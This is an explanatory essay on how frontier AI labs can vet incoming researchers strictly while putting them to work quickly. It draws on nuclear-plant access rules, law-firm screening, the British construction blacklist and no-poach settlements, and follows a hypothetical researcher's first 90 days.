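Waiting is more attractive if checks transfer easily between labs. If Petra's clearance transferred in two days and she had immediate access to the work, she would lose only ten weeks to notice and learning, and would still have nearly 16 useful weeks.

Some people can do valuable work without joining a lab. A theorist can publish from almost anywhere and loses little by waiting, whereas an interpretability researcher has more reason to join a lab early because she needs access to its models. But joining early wouldn't protect a foreign researcher from another order like the one in June 2026, which applied to people already working at Anthropic.

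## How can a lab vet strictly and still put newcomers to work quickly?

A lab could avoid much of the time newcomers spend idle during vetting without weakening any check. It can start checks sooner, run them while newcomers do useful work, and save the deepest ones for the jobs that need them. Labs could also rely on the government's checks or on one another's, but that carries more risk.

### Fewer deep checks, started earlier

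The simplest remedy is to match the depth of the check to the sensitivity of the job, as the SL5 draft does with its five sensitivity levels. Suppose a lab is about to hire 100 researchers, and a basic check takes ten hours of staff time while a deep one takes 60. Deep checks for everyone would take 6,000 hours. If only 20 of the jobs need one, the total is 2,000 hours, and those 20 people wait less.

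But research jobs change, and a researcher who moves to more sensitive work needs a second check. Managers who foresee this may request the top level for everybody, which brings the lab back to 6,000 hours. Thiergart and colleagues propose that labs review each position's level every year and whenever its duties change significantly. That should catch inflated levels, but the researcher would still have to wait for the second check. If her manager expects her to need more access within a year, it's probably better to order the deeper check at the start.

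A lab can also change the job so that it needs less vetting. Nevo suggests in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that staff could access model weights through a security-checked interface that limits how much data comes out. If a model's weights took up a terabyte and the interface released a gigabyte a day, copying them would take 1,000 days. A researcher who can use the weights only this way is a much smaller risk than one who can copy the file.

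A lab can start most checks once a candidate accepts a conditional offer. California generally doesn't let employers ask about convictions before then. In the earlier example, a five-week check delayed Petra by only one week if she resigned at once, but she risked failing it after giving up her old job. The lab could reduce that risk by reviewing her records and questionnaire first, so that she resigns only when those are clear. Interviews with her current colleagues would have to wait until she resigned, because calling them earlier would reveal that she was leaving.

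The lab could also promise a new hire three months' pay if the interviews turn up a problem it can't accept. If that happened to one hire in 50, the promise would cost less than two days' pay per hire. The money wouldn't be much comfort to someone whose visa depends on having a job.

### Working before the result

If a lab gives Petra provisional access, it needs other controls to make up for the unfinished check. The SL5 draft leaves the details to a separate document, but the obvious controls are a supervisor, a log of her prompts and the model's responses, and no way to copy the weights.

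American nuclear plants already do something similar. The eCFR's *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants* allows a plant to restore a worker's access before it finishes checking their employment history, if the access lapsed more than 30 days but no more than a year ago. The plant then has five business days to finish the check, or ten if the delay is outside its control and it knows of nothing disqualifying. If the check is still unfinished by then, the plant must withdraw access. Labs would do well to copy the deadline, since provisional access could otherwise last for months.

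The main drawback of supervision is the time it takes from other staff. If a senior colleague spends five hours a week supervising Petra for four weeks, the lab loses 20 hours of that colleague's work and gains most of a month of Petra's.

These controls protect weights much better than ideas, since Petra might remember a secret training method after reading two sentences about it. So a sensible lab would let her query an unreleased model before it let her read how the team had trained it. Early access adds risk only from people the full check would have caught, since a spy who could pass it would get full access a few weeks later anyway.

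Petra also needs something worth doing in the meantime. She could reproduce a published result on a downloadable model, using her new lab's tools so that the same code can later run on the lab's own models. This would give the lab a dated record that her method started from public material, which could help if her old employer sued. However, the public model may not show the behaviour she was hired to study, and a busy manager might leave her on the project because it's going well. She and her manager should agree on an end date before she starts.

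### How law firms screen new lawyers

Law firms have long hired lawyers who know an opponent's secrets. Suppose a lawyer has been defending a drug company and wants to join the firm that is suing it. Under the American Bar Association's *Rule 1.10* (2023), a model that states can adopt or change, a conflict that bars one lawyer from a case generally bars everyone at her firm. Without an exception, the firm would have to drop the case, turn her down or get the drug company's consent.

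As an exception, the firm can keep the case if it promptly shuts her out of it, which is called screening, and gives her no share of the fee. It must also write to the drug company to describe the screening, confirm that everyone is complying and agree to answer any objections. If the company asks, she and a partner must certify at reasonable intervals that they are still following the rules. Meanwhile, she can work on the firm's other cases.

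The association's delegates approved this change by 226 votes to 191 in February 2009, according to Law Journal Newsletters' *New ABA Ruling on Lateral Hiring* (2009). Some lawyers disliked it because the former client doesn't have to agree. Robert Sall, who sat on two Californian ethics committees, said it "imposes a burden of trust on the former client", according to the Daily Journal's *Lawyers Errant*. But the ABA Journal's *Follow the Middle Road* noted that states with similarly liberal rules had seen no disciplinary complaints and few legal challenges to screens. That is mildly reassuring, though a former client would rarely find out about a careless remark.

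States have disagreed most about lawyers who were central to the old case, whom the model rule lets a firm screen. When the association changed the model rule, half of the state rules that allowed screens didn't allow them for anyone who had played a substantial role or had substantial information. The State Bar of California also proposed allowing screens only in limited situations. Petra did important work at her old lab, so she resembles the lawyers whom the stricter states wouldn't let a firm screen.

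A lab could still borrow parts of this. On Petra's first day, it could name in writing the one project she must stay out of, and twice a year she and her manager could sign a statement that she has stayed out of it. It could also keep her bonus from depending on that project. Her salary needn't change, since the ban on sharing fees probably doesn't cover a lawyer's ordinary pay, according to Massachusetts Lawyers Weekly's *Mid engagement conflicts lateral hires firm mergers* (2020). These steps would take a lawyer a few hours.

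But research ideas are much harder to screen off than a legal case. A case has named parties and eventually ends, and a screened lawyer can spend her days on an unrelated merger. Petra's knowledge of failed techniques is relevant to much of what her new team might try, and the team hired her to work on that very subject. Massachusetts Lawyers Weekly also notes that screens are less likely to work in a very small firm, and an interpretability team might have eight people who talk all day.

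Giving Petra's old lab notice of the screen would be awkward too, because her new lab would have to tell a competitor what it was working on. The labs could ask an outside lawyer to hold the description and reveal it only in a dispute. Even then, AI researchers have no equivalent of the professional discipline that a lawyer can face for breaking a screen.

### Asking the government one question

Nevo wants the US federal cybersecurity agency and the agency that runs security clearances to develop screening for AI staff that balances security with hiring speed. He argues that a lab that spends heavily on security is at a disadvantage if its rivals don't. A shared screening system might reduce that disadvantage, though he thinks it could require exceptions to employment law.

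Strict vetting needn't involve a full clearance. Gekker and colleagues describe an option in which investigators would use only selected parts of the clearance process, such as a check for ties to foreign intelligence. That would suit Petra well, because a private firm could talk to her referees while the government checked for those ties, which only it can do. A narrow search of records should take far less than the eight months for a Top Secret clearance, though there is no published figure.

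Officials may be unable to explain why they don't recommend someone. If a lab hears only that they don't recommend Petra, it can't tell whether they found a real contact or confused her with someone else, and it will almost certainly refuse her access. She would need a way to appeal to someone who can see the file. Gekker and colleagues also warn that overly restrictive vetting can slow research and put off talented people.

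### One check for every lab?

Government clearances can already move with a person, and labs could likewise accept one another's private checks. A nuclear plant, for example, may rely on another plant's checks as long as the other plant has kept its program up to the federal standard. How much of the checking it must repeat depends on how long the worker has been without access.

| Time since access ended on good terms | What the new plant must do |
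|---|---|
| 30 days or less | Get consent, take a personal history and verify identity |
| 31 to 365 days | Complete the rest of the background check; employment history can follow shortly after access returns |
| More than a year but less than three | Cover the time since the worker last had access, and add a psychological assessment |
| Three years or more | Carry out the full initial process |

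Suppose the labs adopted this scheme, and Petra's old lab cut off her access on the day she resigned. If she spent her four weeks' notice at home and then took two weeks' holiday, she would start at the new lab 42 days after losing access. Under the nuclear rule, the gap ends on the day she applies for new access, so if she applied during her notice, she would need only the shortest set of checks.

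Sharing checks would mostly save researchers' time. Suppose the leading labs hire 300 researchers from one another each year. If each check takes 40 hours, sharing them would save 12,000 hours a year, or the work of about seven investigators. If sharing also cut each researcher's wait by three weeks, it would free 900 weeks, or about 17 years, of research time.

However, a shared system spreads refusals as well as approvals. A plant can't admit someone whom another plant has refused, even under escort, until that person has completed the full initial process. Under the regulation, workers must consent to the check and can correct errors in it. A plant that refuses someone must tell them why, and they can ask for an impartial review. If a plant suspends access only because its own paperwork is late, it can't report that as a refusal, and it must delete the record of the suspension once the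 check comes back clear.

Those protections might not be enough for AI labs. A nuclear plant gains little by harming a worker who leaves for another plant, but a lab that has just lost Petra to its main competitor might benefit if her file made her look unreliable.

### How a shared file can go wrong

The British construction industry shows what can happen when employers share a file in secret. Ian Kerr kept records on thousands of workers, many of them union members or people who had raised health and safety concerns. Building firms checked applicants' names with him, and people in his files lost work, according to the Information Commissioner's Office's *Construction employment deny list*. One entry read "ex-shop steward, definite problem". More than 40 companies used the database and paid £3,000 a year for access, according to Out-Law, a legal news service. The regulator raided Kerr's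 office in 2009, and in 2016 construction firms agreed to a settlement worth millions of pounds with trade unions.

AI safety researchers have reason to take this seriously, because if one of them left a lab in protest, a manager could easily record that as poor judgement or a risk of leaks. A shared file should therefore hold only the level of the check, its date and its result, and leave out former managers' opinions and the person's reasons for leaving.

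Sharing could also turn into an agreement not to hire. The US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Requires Six High Tech Companies to Stop Entering into Anticompetitive Employee Solicitation Agreements* describes a 2010 settlement with Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar over agreements not to "cold call" one another's staff. Four of the agreements bound both companies, including one between Apple and Google, and a fifth stopped Google from approaching Intuit's employees. Senior executives managed the agreements, and Apple kept a "Do Not Call List" of companies.

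None of the agreements was limited to particular jobs, products, places or periods, so the Department of Justice considered them broader than any collaboration between the companies could require. For five years, the settlement banned any agreement that kept the companies from competing for employees. The companies admitted no wrongdoing, and Google said there was no evidence that its policy had hindered hiring or affected wages, according to eWeek's *Google, Apple, Others Lift No Poaching Ban*.

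A vetting system could have a similar effect without anyone writing a list. If Petra's new lab had to ask her old one for her file before making an offer, the old lab would learn that she was leaving. It could offer her more money or take six weeks to reply. After a few such delays, each lab might stop approaching the other's researchers.

Labs that explicitly agreed not to poach each other's employees would take a serious legal risk. The FTC says such agreements may bring criminal liability under guidelines it issued with the Justice Department in January 2025. Sharing employment data through an independent body wouldn't automatically solve the problem, because exchanging competitively sensitive data of this kind may be illegal even through a third party, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

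It would probably be safer for Petra to hold the result herself. An independent body could give her a certificate with the level and date of her check, which she could show to any lab. The body wouldn't need to know her salary or where she was applying, and her old lab would learn nothing until she resigned. If the body later found a problem, it would tell her and her current employer. The labs would still have to agree on a common standard, and a cautious lab might insist on repeating the interview.

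### Vetting outsiders in advance

The same body could vet safety researchers outside the frontier labs, at universities and nonprofits. If one lab then pulled ahead and needed help, these researchers could start within days. In a related effort, the British defence think tank RUSI drew on 39 experts, including people from frontier labs, to work out how outsiders could safely examine models (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*). RUSI wants several kinds of organisation, not just the labs, to help govern that access.

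Checking 100 researchers at, say, $10,000 each would cost $1 million, which is very little for a frontier lab. Who chooses the researchers matters more. Labs might leave out their sharpest critics, and a government might leave out its own critics or everyone of certain nationalities. A charitable funder would be more independent of both, but it couldn't search intelligence records and might favour researchers it already supports.

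I think it would work best if labs paid into a common fund and an independent panel chose the researchers. A lab could still refuse someone access to a particular system, but it would have to give the panel a reason. Much of the money would be wasted if no lab ever called on the researchers. The checks would also go out of date, and under the SL5 draft's schedule the panel would have to repeat them every 13 to 18 months.

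### Petra's first 90 days

In this hypothetical timetable, Petra joins a lab from a rival to do alignment research, using interpretability to find out whether safety training has changed how a model makes decisions or only how it behaves in tests. Her deep check starts when she accepts the offer and takes eight weeks. She clears the quick records check within a few days, then resigns and serves four weeks' notice, so the deep check finishes around day 28 of her new job.

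| Stage | What happens | What Petra can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Before she starts | The deep check begins; a lawyer writes a narrow screen around her old team's secret method | Nothing inside the lab |
| Days 1 to 10 | She signs the screen, confirms she has brought no files and learns the tools | Ordinary systems and downloadable models |
| Days 11 to 28 | She reproduces a published result on a public model; four approvers consider her first compartment at the same time | An unreleased model, through a logged interface and with a supervisor, but no training secrets |
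| Days 29 to 60 | The check is complete and she joins the compartment | The model's internals, through an interface that limits how much data comes out, and details of its safety training |
| Days 61 to 90 | She runs her own experiments and joins a second compartment if she needs it | Other relevant parts of the training recipe, but still no way to copy the weights |

If the lab had started the eight-week check only when she arrived, and then asked the four approvers one after another, she would have joined her first compartment on day 85 instead of day 29.

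If the check runs late, Petra stays at the provisional stage and her manager reviews the delay every week. She can still work on the public model and keep testing the unreleased one under supervision. The screen stays in place after day 90, but the lawyer reviews it every six months and lifts it if her old lab has published the method.
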